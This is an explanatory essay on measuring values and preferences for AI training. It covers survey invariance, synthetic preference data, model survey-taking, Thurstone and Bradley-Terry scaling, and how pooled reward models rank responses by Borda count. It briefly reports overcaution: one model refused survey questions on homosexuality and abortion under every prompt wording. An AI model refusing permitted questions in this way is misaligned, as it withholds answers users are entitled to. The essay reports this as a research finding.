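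The closest example comes from research on hate speech. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, analysed 50,000 social media comments that 10,000 annotators had rated on ten questions, such as whether a comment was insulting or called for violence. Their model treats each rating as the joint result of how hateful the comment is, how demanding the question is and how severe the annotator is. Unlike a school test, which measures the person answering, it measures the comment and treats the annotator as part of the instrument. Among comments with the same estimated hatefulness, annotators gave higher ratings to those that targeted their own racial group. The researchers call this "sensitivity" rather than "bias" because these annotators may have noticed insults that others missed.

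AI researchers also use DIF analysis on tests with right answers that are taken by AI models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares translated questions with their English originals. On average, 48% of items in a mathematics benchmark and 32% in a general knowledge benchmark were significantly easier or harder than in English, after adjustment for overall differences. The tools therefore exist, but there is no public record of their use in preference datasets.

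### How ten measures became a map of the world's values

The World Values Survey has asked people about religion, family and politics since 1981. Inglehart and Welzel summarise the differences between countries' answers with two dimensions, traditional to secular-rational and survival to self-expression. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) lists the ten measures these dimensions are based on. Eight are single questions, on happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, national pride, and whether homosexuality and abortion can be justified. The other two are short indices, one of people's priorities for their country and one of the qualities they want children to learn.

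Inglehart and Welzel averaged each country's answers and then applied factor analysis. In countries where people say that God is very important, they also tend to report more national pride and respect for authority. These answers define the traditional end of one dimension. In countries where more people sign petitions and accept homosexuality, people also tend to report more trust and happiness. These answers define the self-expression end of a second dimension. The two dimensions account for more than 70% of the variation between countries on the ten measures. Because the analysis uses national averages, answers that go together across countries need not go together among individuals within a country.

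### The dispute over comparing countries

Researchers often test whether a value index is comparable by using a model of how people answer each question. In the model, an answer equals a starting point, plus the person's score on the value multiplied by how strongly the question is linked to that value, plus error. Suppose that scores for emancipative values, which emphasise personal freedom and equality, run from 0 to 1, and that, ignoring error, a person's acceptance of divorce on a 10-point scale equals 2 plus 6 times their score. Someone who scores 0.5 will answer 5. If the starting point in another country is 4, perhaps because divorce is a routine legal matter there, a person with the same values will answer 7. The countries' average answers would then suggest a difference in values that does not exist.

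Researchers test invariance in stages. They check whether the same questions group together in each country, then whether each question is equally strongly related to the trait being measured, and then whether people with the same level of that trait give the same answers on average. Comparing country averages requires all three.

José Alemán and Dwayne Woods applied such tests in 2015 and concluded that the survey's value measures were not comparable across the full range of countries. In *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, Rudnev recalls trying something similar, but the model never produced a solution because the countries differed too much.

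Welzel and Inglehart replied that the test did not suit their index. The test assumes that an underlying value causes the answers, as a room's temperature causes the readings on several thermometers. They saw the index more as a combination of its parts, like a cost-of-living index, which is useful even if rents and food prices do not rise together. They also noted that the index correlates strongly with many other things.

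Rudnev objects that a middling score is then ambiguous. One country might get it because its people tolerate homosexuality, and another because its people want children to be independent. He also argues that strong correlations do not show what an index measures, which was the weakness of scoring by prediction alone. *Comparability of Formative Measures* (Sokolov, 2021) adds that a simple combined index still assumes that people in every nation use the answer scales in the same way. Sokolov had reported in 2018 that the emancipative values index as a whole failed the test across countries, but that one part of it, on attitudes such as acceptance of abortion, could be compared.

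In 2021 Welzel and colleagues went further and called non-invariance an overstated problem. They argued that it often results from the arithmetic of scales with fixed ends. If half the people in one country say yes to each of two yes-or-no questions, the answers can correlate perfectly. If 50% in another country say yes to the first and only 5% to the second, the correlation cannot exceed 0.23, because most of those who say yes to the first must say no to the second. The correlations would differ even if everyone understood the questions identically. They also argued that non-invariance does no harm, since the index relates to other variables as theory predicts.

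Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) replied in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that Welzel's team had not adequately justified treating the index as a combination of parts. They added that existing factor models for ordered answer categories can deal with answers that bunch at one end of a scale, and that checking an index against other variables cannot establish that its scores are comparable, because the check assumes they are. They also gave two examples in which ignoring non-invariance substantially distorted the conclusions. In *Against the Mainstream* (2023), Welzel's team repeated that differences between group averages can produce non-invariance artificially and that the index still predicts well.

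Welzel and colleagues are right that failing the test does not prove that people understood the questions differently. But if the test is inconclusive, we still lack evidence that the scores are comparable, and showing that they predict well does not provide it. The index may be adequate for describing broad patterns across countries, but a claim that two particular countries differ by a few points needs more support.

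### PLURAL: from survey answers to half a million preferences

AI researchers have begun to turn these surveys into training data. For *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) started from the Integrated Values Survey, which merges the World Values Survey with a European one and covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. They sorted its questions into 59 groups and kept the 41 about what people ought to do, dropping questions about facts or personal habits. Then they drew 100 people from each of 20 countries, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education.

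For each person and question group, a language model received the person's demographic profile, the questions and the answers. It wrote a user's request, a reply that fitted the answers and a plausible reply that did not. A second step expanded the replies to a chatbot's usual length. This produced about 500,000 synthetic preferences, all in English. None of the people surveyed had seen or judged a chatbot's reply.

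The first check was how much of the original signal had survived. A simple classifier could identify which of five countries a person came from 89% of the time using the survey answers and 78% of the time using the synthetic preferences, compared with 20% by chance. This is encouraging, but the language model had access to each person's country, so some of the signal may have come from associations the model had already learned about that country.

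They then trained a separate copy of a small Llama model on the preferences from each of the five countries. They tested the models against a different study, GLOBE, which surveyed middle managers in 62 societies and scored each society on nine dimensions, such as respect for hierarchy. An AI judge scored the models' answers to 900 dilemmas on the same dimensions. Training reduced the average distance between a model's scores and its country's GLOBE scores by 15.7% for Japan, the smallest reduction, and 27.7% for India, the largest. Telling the original model which country the user came from reduced the distance by at most 6.3%.

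People in three countries also compared replies without knowing which model had written them, and picked the one more typical of their country's values.

| Probability of choosing the PLURAL-trained model | India | Brazil | Japan | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against the original model | 72% | 58% | 71% | 66% |
| Against a model trained on Community Alignment | 62% | 52% | – | 57% |

Neither Brazilian result was statistically significant, nor was the overall advantage over Community Alignment. The researchers also chose the 36 prompts on which the models' scores differed most, so the advantage would probably be smaller on ordinary requests.

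The trained models varied only about 18% as much as the GLOBE profiles of the countries they were meant to represent. Much of the improvement may therefore come from a change that all five models shared, such as moving away from the original model's American habits. Scoring each model against the other countries' profiles, such as the Indian model against Brazil's, would help show how much of the improvement was specific to each country.

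Each conversion in this process also rests on an assumption.

| Conversion | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Survey answer to value | People in all 20 countries understood the question alike |
| Value to preferred reply | People who hold a value want a chatbot to express it |
| Preferred reply to full scenario | The language model added details that fit the person, not a stereotype |
| Many people to one model | A country's average is a sensible target |
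| Model's replies to GLOBE score | Managers' answers describe the whole country, and the AI judge scores correctly |

Inferring which reply a person would prefer from their values is the hardest step to defend. A devout person may want a chatbot to stay out of religion, and someone who thinks children should be obedient may still want advice that presents both sides. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) describes a study design that could test this inference. Participants complete two standard value questionnaires and also judge AI responses to specific questions, so researchers can check whether the questionnaire answers predict the judgments. Participants answer once for themselves and once for what their community expects. PLURAL's evaluation did not separate community expectations from stereotypes.

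### What happens when a model takes the survey

Researchers also put survey questions to AI models and compare the answers with those of real populations. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested this practice on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The study gave the models 180 opinion questions and changed only the layout, by reversing the order of the options or asking for a number instead of the full text of an answer. The models' answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

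They then told the models to answer as people from 15 countries would. With a standard prompt, the gap between the models' answers and people's answers was about six times the gap between people in different countries. A prompt tuned on real answers reduced this to about twice. Averaging probably explains part of the gap, because a country's average usually falls between the answer options, while a model that always gives the same answer can only match one of them.

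Khan and colleagues also re-examined a claim that GPT-4o values the lives of people from some countries above others. The model ranked countries unequally when forced to choose, but when they added a "no preference" option, it chose that option in every comparison. As with the Moral Machine, the forced choice created at least part of the apparent preference, although a model may also have learned that neutrality is the acceptable answer.

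A model can match a population's average answers without resembling the people in it. People's answers to different questions are correlated. For example, people who want religion to play a larger role in society are more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, asked four small models 143 World Values Survey questions many times, treating each run as one respondent.

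A Mistral model matched Americans most closely when it explained its reasoning before answering and had some randomness in its answers. Its average squared difference from the American averages was 0.022, within the range of differences between Western countries. Without the randomness, the difference rose to 0.188, nearly three times the gap between Germany and Iran.

Libovický then compared how answers to different questions correlated with each other. On his measure, any two human populations were 0.64 to 0.95 apart, but the best-matching model was 1.62 from Americans. The model's answers correlated too strongly, so one opinion predicted the others better than it does in people. Comparing averages would have missed this difference, which is close to what researchers use invariance tests to detect between countries.

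Nguyen and Ahmad asked whether a model's position on the Inglehart–Welzel map is precise enough to interpret. They gave the ten measures to 12 models, using 30 versions of the instructions that varied in tone and in how they described the respondent. They also repeated one version ten times to estimate random variation. For each model and question, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

(variation between repeats + variation between wordings) / variation between models

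If a model's answers have a standard deviation of 0.5 across repeats and 1.0 across wordings, and the models' averages have a standard deviation of 1.2, the ratio of noise to signal is (0.5 + 1.0) / 1.2, or 1.25. Noise exceeded signal in 49 of 117 cases (42%). Changing the tone from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries.

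The 42% depends on which models the researchers chose, because the "signal" is how much the models differ from each other. Models that shared the same values would produce high ratios even if each was fairly steady. The position shifts do not have this problem.

Llama 3.1 refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 versions, and AceGPT, an Arabic-language model, refused the one on national pride. Safety training tends to suppress answers on the contested subjects that best distinguish countries, so the missing answers are not random.

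### Does a questionnaire validated on people work on a model?

The evidence that validates a questionnaire concerns the people who took it, showing, for instance, that those who call themselves talkative also deny being quiet. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Meyer and colleagues that checked for this kind of pattern in 56 models across 29 questionnaires. People's scores on oppositely worded questions correlated at between −0.69 and −0.82, as they should. The models' scores correlated at between +0.61 and +0.81, because the models tended to agree, or disagree, with both wordings. Such habits accounted for 81–90% of the variation in the models' answers and 9–16% in people's.

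*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) used AI models to simulate survey respondents, then ran a formal invariance test comparing them with real ones. The fit was slightly short of acceptable even at the loosest stage, which requires only that the same questions group together, and it was worse at the stricter stages.

A model's survey answers are also a poor guide to what it does elsewhere. Didenko and colleagues cite STONIC, a benchmark in which the median correlation between models' answers to a value questionnaire and how the same models completed written situations was 0.04. Researchers therefore have to validate a human questionnaire again for use with models.

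Such surveys may still be worth using. People do ask chatbots whether abortion can be justified, so how a chatbot answers matters as behaviour even if it reveals no underlying value. The surveys also offer human answers from about 90 countries, which no newly written test can match.

Broad findings may hold even when the data are too noisy to support precise ones. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map fell on its self-expression side, including four from China. Meta's researchers found a similar result for 21 models by classifying replies to everyday requests. Agreement between the two methods is better evidence than either result alone, but it does not extend to the map's other dimension, where Nguyen and Ahmad's models fell on both sides.

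Rankings of models may also be steadier than their scores. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models 224 short dilemmas based on the same two dimensions. The models' scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale when the researchers changed the topic, language or role, but their ranking stayed broadly the same. However, the main test did not vary the order of the options, and the option that raised the score came second in 91% of the cases the researchers could classify, so a model that habitually picks the second option would rank high under every condition. A small pilot found no substantial order effects, but its details were not recorded.

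Most models in these studies are small or superseded, so the exact figures may not hold for the newest ones. The checks remain uncommon. Didenko and colleagues reviewed 14 earlier instruments for measuring models' values and found such reliability statistics for only three. Nguyen and Ahmad recommend reporting a margin of uncertainty with every position on the map and dropping any question whose noise exceeds its signal. In their own data, that rule would remove a median of four of the ten questions per model, and the rest would no longer place the model on the same map as people.

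## From choices to a scale: Thurstone, Bradley and Terry

Even when everyone understands a question the same way, their answers are only choices between two things, but reward models and public rankings need numbers. The usual method of converting choices into numbers dates from the 1920s and relies on a testable assumption.

### Measuring the seriousness of crimes

For *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), L. L. Thurstone paired each of 19 offences with every other, making 171 pairs. He had 266 students at the University of Chicago underline the more serious offence in each pair. They had to guess if the two seemed equal.

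Thurstone treated the size of a majority as a distance. If 90% of people call crime A worse than crime B, and 55% call B worse than C, then A and B are further apart than B and C. To convert majorities into units, he assumed that impressions of the same item vary, so forgery might seem grave on one occasion and petty on another. People choose whichever crime seems worse at that moment, so one that is slightly less serious on average will still be judged worse fairly often.

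*A Law of Comparative Judgment*, from the same year, turns this into a formula:

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the two items' average positions on the scale. To find x₁₂, we look up the share of people who chose item 1 in a table of the normal distribution, where 50% becomes 0, 75% becomes 0.67 and 90% becomes 1.28. Each σ is how much impressions of that item vary, and r is the correlation between the two impressions. They might be correlated because, for example, a generous mood improves both.

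In the simplest case, impressions of every item vary equally and independently. With that variation as the unit, the formula simplifies to S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142 × x₁₂. Since 75.4% of the students thought forgery worse than bootlegging, forgery is about 0.97 units more serious. Thurstone warned against assuming equal variation "without experimental test". *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example in which 71% of people prefer B to A and 71% prefer C to B, but impressions of C vary the most and impressions of A the least. The distance from B to C is then one and a half times the distance from A to B, although the majorities are identical. An evasive chatbot response might distort a scale that assumes equal variation in the same way, if readers' impressions of it vary widely.

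Thurstone then used his scale to predict the share of students who would judge one offence worse than another. He predicted that 83% would call seduction, then a crime, worse than forgery, and 82% had done so. A few predictions were wrong by 8 or 9 percentage points. Although 56% of students judged homicide worse than rape, the scale ranked rape as the worst offence because of the comparisons with other offences. Thurstone thought this reversal might be due to chance.

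Thurstone was more worried about combining judgements from different people. His law describes one person who judges the same pair hundreds of times, but he had only one judgement of each pair from each student. He called substituting a group for one person "a weak point in the argument", and thought it safe only if the group was not "split in some curious way". Preference datasets make the same substitution, usually with far fewer judgements of each pair.

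### The Bradley-Terry model

In the late 1920s, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published a method for rating chess players that is now called the Bradley-Terry model. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952 while working on taste tests. The model gives each item a positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects many ways to derive the model. One of the simplest assumes that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 in each case, so A should beat C with odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time.

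The model follows from this rule. If C has a strength of 1 and every other item has a strength equal to its odds of beating C, then B has a strength of 3 and A has a strength of 9. The odds between any two items are the ratio of their strengths, so A's odds against B are 9/3, or 3 to 1. A reward model's scores are the natural logarithms of these strengths: 0 for C, 1.10 for B and 2.20 for A.

To fit a reward model, developers minimise a loss, a number that grows as the model's predictions get worse. For one comparison it is

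loss = −ln(1/(1 + e^(−*d*)))

where *d* is the preferred response's score minus the rejected response's. If A scores 1.10 more than B, the loss is 0.29 when an annotator prefers A and 1.39 when an annotator prefers B. When three-quarters of annotators prefer A, the average loss is lowest at a gap of exactly 1.10. A wider gap would reduce the loss on the majority's choices, but increase it by more on the minority's.

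### A prediction that can fail

Researchers can check the 90% by asking people to compare A with C directly. Weaker assumptions allow a wider range of results.

| Assumption | Predicted share preferring A to C |
|---|---|
| Weak transitivity: the majorities form a consistent order | At least 50% |
| Strong transitivity: the longer step gives at least as large a majority as either shorter one | At least 75% |
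| Bradley-Terry model | 90% |
| Thurstone's simplest case | 91% |

If 80% prefer A to C, the responses have a consistent order, but the Bradley-Terry model gets the spacing wrong. If most people prefer C to A, the majorities form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors, and no set of scores can reproduce them.

A cycle in a few individual choices is weak evidence against a single scale. Even if the model is exactly right, three single choices with these shares will form a cycle about 11% of the time, and three choices made by coin toss will do so 25% of the time. Only a cycle in the majorities, measured on enough people, rules out a single scale of this kind.

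One person's preferences can form such a cycle. Suppose three responses get slightly warmer and slightly less accurate from first to last. Someone may prefer the warmer response in each neighbouring pair, but prefer the first to the third because the difference in accuracy is too large to ignore.

A group's preferences can also form a cycle when each person's are consistent. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example with three people. In an equivalent version, one person ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split on every pair.

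In 1954 Bradley published a test of fit, which compares the model with one that gives each pair its own proportion of wins. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, applied it to 372 choices between four versions of a product. Version 1 beat version 2 in 28 of 140 choices, where the model predicted about 24. The other predictions were also close, and the test did not reject the model. In Bradley's experience, the model usually fitted data on food and consumer products. When it failed, one item often had a characteristic that the others lacked. Thurstone (1929), in *The Measurement of Psychological Value*, had made the similar point that a measurement describes one attribute of an object, so counting a table's legs does not completely describe the table.

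### What a score leaves out

A 75% share for A, like InstructGPT's agreement rate, does not show whether everyone leans mildly towards A or three-quarters of people are certain of A and the rest are certain of B. The model fits the same gap between A and B in both cases.

Combining people's choices can also hide strong preferences. In Bradley and Terry's 1952 example, two judges compared roast pork from pigs raised on three diets. Each diet appeared in ten of each judge's comparisons. Diet 1 won once with one judge and seven times with the other. The three diets' combined totals were 8, 12 and 10 wins, which suggested no clear preference, but a separate test showed that the judges disagreed by more than chance would easily explain.

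More pairwise choices from different people would not solve the problem if nobody recorded who made which choice. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and rankings of at least three responses are necessary. For example, suppose half of a group ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, just as it would if everyone answered at random. But nobody in the divided group ranks B first, whereas a third of the random group would.

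The scores also have no natural zero, since only the differences between them matter. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so the zero can differ from prompt to prompt. A career answer that scores 3 is therefore not necessarily better than a poem that scores 1, and a developer should not discard every prompt whose best response falls below a fixed score.

The gap between two scores also doesn't show how much the difference matters. It reflects how consistently people choose, and they can agree almost unanimously about something trivial. If 95% of annotators prefer a response without a spelling mistake to one with it, the gap is 2.94. If only 60% prefer a safe response to one that recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, because the others don't notice the danger, the gap is 0.41.

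### Michell's objection

The Australian psychologist Joel Michell argued in 1997 that psychologists had assumed the attributes they studied were quantities and built instruments to measure them without checking. An attribute is a quantity only if its amounts add up, as lengths do when someone lays two rods end to end. Other attributes may have only an order. Diamond scratches quartz and quartz scratches chalk, but these facts do not show which gap in hardness is larger. Whether intelligence or helpfulness is a quantity is a question of fact. Psychologists could leave such questions untested partly because S. S. Stevens had defined measurement in 1946 as assigning numbers by a rule.

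A pragmatist can reply that a scale needs only to be useful, as in the engineering defence of reward models. Thurstone called his scale "at best an artificial construct". In *The Measurement of Value* he described its unit as "frankly subjective", but added that the method provides checks of internal consistency. Lambert and colleagues observe that such disputes have rarely been settled in theory, and that each field has instead agreed on its own methods.

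The reply is strong if developers use scores only to predict choices. But reinforcement learning pushes a model towards a higher average score, so a larger gain on some answers can outweigh a small loss on others. This treats the gaps between scores as amounts, and their relative sizes depend on the formula. The gap for a 99% majority is 4.2 times the gap for a 75% majority in the Bradley-Terry model, but only 3.4 times in Thurstone's simplest case. Since the two models usually fit data about equally well, the choices provide little evidence about which ratio is right.

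### New tests, and what a wrong model recovers

The Bradley-Terry model would describe Thurstone's 171 shares with only 18 independent distances. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that using so few distances limits what the model can represent. It also makes the model testable, and statisticians have recently improved the tests.

Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, provide a test for the whole family of models in which choices depend on the difference between two scores. It can check only pairs that people have compared. The usual tests of transitivity assume that preferences are transitive and look for evidence against it, so a small dataset can pass because it contains too little evidence. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, starts by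 assuming that preferences are not transitive and requires evidence of a consistent order. Toyoda's simulations use 100 to 900 comparisons of each pair.

The chain from 75% to 90% shows why tests need so much data. With 100 comparisons of A with B and 100 of B with C, the prediction for A against C could fall anywhere from about 83% to 94% because of sampling error.

The clearest recent failures of a single scale come from AI models' own choices. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, repeatedly asked seven models to choose between jokes, people in Moral Machine dilemmas, cities by population and isotopes by half-life. Even when the wording and order stayed fixed, the models' choices were more inconsistent than a single scale with the same noise for every item could explain. One model would sacrifice a male athlete before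 a male executive, and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that each model contains several consistent orderings and draws on one at a time. A mixture of orderings often predicted new choices better, but the orderings need not reflect different sets of values. Patchy knowledge may produce the same pattern, because one model's choices about city populations required the equivalent of nearly five orderings, even though populations have only one correct order. Thurstone's fuller law, which allows some items to be more ambiguous than others, could also explain some of the milder inconsistencies, though not the cycle.

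Fitting the Bradley-Terry model produces scores even when the model is wrong. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that, with enough data, the predictions from these scores come as close to the true shares as the model allows, with more weight on the pairs that appear more often. The developer's choice of pairs can therefore decide the ranking. Suppose that, in the three-person cycle, annotators see A against B ten times as often as either other pair. The fitted model ranks A first, C second and B last. If they see B against C ten times as often instead, the model ranks B first and C last, although nobody's preferences have changed.

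Pukdee and colleagues also show that some datasets fit the Bradley-Terry model because of how developers built them. If a developer draws the "preferred" responses from a good source and the "rejected" ones independently from a bad source, the data will fit the model automatically. A good fit to such data is no evidence that human preferences lie on one scale.

### Do reward-model builders run these tests?

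The documented routine for building reward models does not include tests of fit. Developers report how often a reward model picks the response that annotators preferred, but this cannot replace a test of fit, because a model that predicts A will be chosen over C 90% of the time still picks the right favourite if the true share is 60%.

Most datasets could not support a test for cycles anyway. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which presents a collection of preferences between long answers, notes that such a test requires at least three answers to the same question. InstructGPT's annotators judged several answers to each prompt, but they ranked them. One person's ranking cannot contain a cycle, so the format would have hidden any inconsistency that separate pairwise choices might have revealed.

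Liu and colleagues, who built the Skywork reward models, acknowledge that human preferences are often intransitive. They describe the Bradley-Terry model as a "smooth surrogate" for them, and they correct conflicting labels or give them less weight. This may remove real mistakes, since their combined human and AI process agreed with human judgements on 84% of subjective comparisons, against 76% for human annotation alone. But if developers treat a conflict with the reward model as a sign of a bad label, they can no longer use the cleaned data to test the reward model's assumption.

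Researchers have checked AI judges more often. *LFQA-HP-1M* reports cycles at rates from 4.7% for GPT-4o to 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. Some cycles will occur by chance, so these rates are hard to interpret without a baseline. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of AI models' taste in films, provides two baselines, the rate from tossing coins and the rate that the fitted Bradley-Terry model would produce. It also tests that fitted model's predictions on pairs left out of the fitting. Developers could run the same checks on reward models.

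A large developer could afford a direct test on people. With three responses to each of 20 prompts and 100 judgements of each pair of responses, the test would need 6,000 labels. At Lambert's estimate of $1 to $10 a label, that would cost $6,000 to $60,000.

### Doing without a single scale

A general preference model gives each response a list of numbers and calculates the preference between two responses from both their lists, so it can represent a cycle. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tested one on cycles constructed by switching criteria between comparisons, for example by preferring A to B for honesty and B to C for helpfulness. The test shows that the model can learn cycles, but it doesn't show whether annotators produce them.

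Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that a general preference model with lists of a fixed length, despite its extra flexibility, cannot always represent a response that beats every member of a cycle. Their remedy is to add an ordinary score to the lists, which improved a small Gemma model's results on RewardBench 2 by 1.23%. That benchmark mostly tests for correct answers, so the gain is weak evidence about cycles in people's tastes.

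Nash learning also changes the goal of training from maximising a score to finding a way of responding that no alternative would beat more than half the time. In the three-person cycle, the solution gives A, B and C a third of the time each, as a good player of rock, paper, scissors would. Developers who adopt it give up the idea that each question has one best answer, and users may get different answers for reasons unrelated to their needs. Developers also lose a single number that they can inspect or use to sort responses. If a model must judge each pair separately, choosing among 16 responses can take 120 comparisons instead of 16 scores, though general preference models avoid most of that extra computation.

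Nash learning still combines everyone's preferences. If 51% of people prefer A to every alternative, its unpenalised solution always gives A, and the other 49% never get the answer they prefer.

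## Averaging over people: the average man and the pooled reward

Most reward models combine many annotators' choices into one score for each response. Researchers have been combining measurements of different people's bodies into single numbers since the 1830s, and have learned when the result is useful and when it fits nobody.

### From the position of a star to the average man

An astronomer who measures a star's position 20 times gets 20 slightly different answers. Averaging them works because the star has one true position, and errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. Quetelet, an astronomer, applied the same calculation to people. The Atlantic's *How the Idea of a 'Normal' Person Got Invented* (2016) reports that in the early 1840s he averaged the chest measurements of 5,738 Scottish soldiers and got just over 39¾ inches.

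The measurements clustered symmetrically around the mean, in the same bell-shaped pattern as an astronomer's errors. *Tales of Statisticians* dates Quetelet's first publication on this symmetry to 1844. He reasoned that the soldiers' chests varied much as if someone had clumsily measured one soldier thousands of times. On this view, the mean was the type nature intended, and each real soldier differed from it by accident.

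Quetelet knew that some averages describe no type. Hankins (1908), in *Adolphe Quetelet as Statistician*, reports that Quetelet distinguished "means properly so called" from "arithmetic means", such as the average height of the houses in a street. Quetelet took the bell-shaped pattern as the sign of a proper mean. But many small, independent influences on growth, such as diet and illness, add up to the same pattern even when there is no type. Spearman's argument for a general factor had a similar weakness.

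The French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot raised a different objection in 1843, that a man with the average height, weight and limb lengths might not be a possible man. In the same way, averaging the sides of several right-angled triangles usually doesn't give a right-angled triangle. For example, triangles with sides of 3, 4 and 5 and of 5, 12 and 13 average to 4, 8 and 9, but 4² + 8² is 80 and 9² is 81.

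### Daniels's search for an average airman

In *The "Average Man"?*, Daniels (1952) looked for an average man among 4,063 US Air Force flyers. He counted a man as approximately average on a measurement if his value was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean. This band included roughly the middle 30% of the men and was usually at least as wide as a full clothing size. Daniels then took the measurements one at a time, eliminating the men who fell outside the band.

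| Measurement | Men still average | Expected if measurements were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| Chest circumference | 302 | 266 |
| Sleeve length | 143 | 82 |
| Crotch height | 73 | 22 |
| Torso circumference | 28 | 6 |
| Hip circumference | 12 | 1.6 |
| Neck circumference | 6 | 0.7 |
| Waist circumference | 3 | 0.2 |
| Thigh circumference | 2 | 0.05 |
| Crotch length | 0 | 0.01 |

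The last column multiplies the shares of men who were average on each measurement, which assumes that the measurements are independent, so that a man's height, for example, doesn't help predict his sleeve length. On that assumption, only about 0.01 men would have been average on all ten measurements, so it is not surprising that nobody was. Real measurements are correlated, which is why more men remained after most steps than the last column predicts.

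The result also depends on the width of the band. If "average" had meant within one standard deviation of the mean, which covers about 68% of people, about 90 of the 4,063 men would have passed ten unrelated tests. A man who fails one test may also still be easy to fit. When Daniels compared 100 measurements of one of the last two men with the middle 40% of the population, 62 fell within that range.

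Daniels chose his ten measurements for their use in clothing design, although in the popular version of this story, pilots were crashing because engineers had built cockpits for the average man. He did write that measurements for cockpits or seats would have given much the same result. Adjustable seats, which the popular version credits to his discovery, reportedly came earlier. In a 1946 report for the Army Air Forces, Randall and colleagues described fighter seats that slid up and down on tubes. They complained that raising the seat for a short pilot also moved him away from the rudder pedals.

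*A contemporary investigation into anthropometric dimensions and applications for design* repeated Daniels's method on two modern databases and found a few people who passed all ten tests. The highest count was three, from a military database with men and women pooled. All three were men, and no women were left after the sixth test. A pooled average can therefore fit one group much worse than another.

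Daniels proposed designing for a range of sizes. A doorway as high as the average man would make about half the men stoop, but one built for a man of 6 feet 1 inch would let 95% of them through. Fewer people fit as the number of measurements grows. If a garment suits 90% of people on each of ten unrelated measurements, it suits only 35% of them on all ten. Daniels told engineers to bring each such problem to his laboratory, because nobody could publish every combination in advance.

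### What a pooled reward model ranks

A reward model ranks responses by averaging how often each one wins, whereas Quetelet averaged the chest measurements themselves. Training therefore moves a language model towards responses that score well, which need not be a blend of everyone's favourites.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. The annotator's identity is usually hidden context, because developers pool everyone's choices. Siththaranjan et al. prove that when annotators differ, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to their pooled choices ranks responses by Borda count, the average share of people who prefer a response to each of the alternatives. Borda, a French mathematician, proposed this count as a voting rule in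 the eighteenth century. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of responses appears equally often.

This happens because the fitting procedure adjusts the scores until each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the responses that won more often must have higher scores.

Suppose 55% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and 45% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each response wins.

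| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

A majority prefers A to each of its rivals, but B has the highest Borda count because everyone prefers it to C. The best-fitting reward model scores B about 0.53 above A, so it predicts that 63% of people prefer B to A, but only 45% do.

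If the developer drops C, only the comparison between A and B is left, and A wins. So whether A or B ranks higher depends on C, which everyone thinks is worse than B.

The rule also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 55% falsely ranked B last, the Borda counts would be 55% for A, 50% for C and 45% for B, so their favourite, A, would win. Paid annotators rarely know enough about each other to try this, but an organised group of volunteers might.

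### Why choices do not reveal the best average

Choosing B may be right, depending on how much people value each response. Suppose we could measure this on a scale from 0 to 1. If the majority values A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the minority values B at 1 and A at 0, the average value is 0.55 for A and about 0.95 for B. But if the majority values B at only 0.1 and the minority values A at 0.8, A averages 0.91 and B about 0.51. The rankings are the same in both cases, so collecting more of them would never show which response is better on average.

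Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. If mentioning the grant lowers a response's value by 0.05 for these users, who make up 80% of the total, and raises it by 0.9 for the other 20%, then mentioning it raises the average value by 0.14. But 80% of users prefer the response without it, so a pooled reward model learns to score that response higher.

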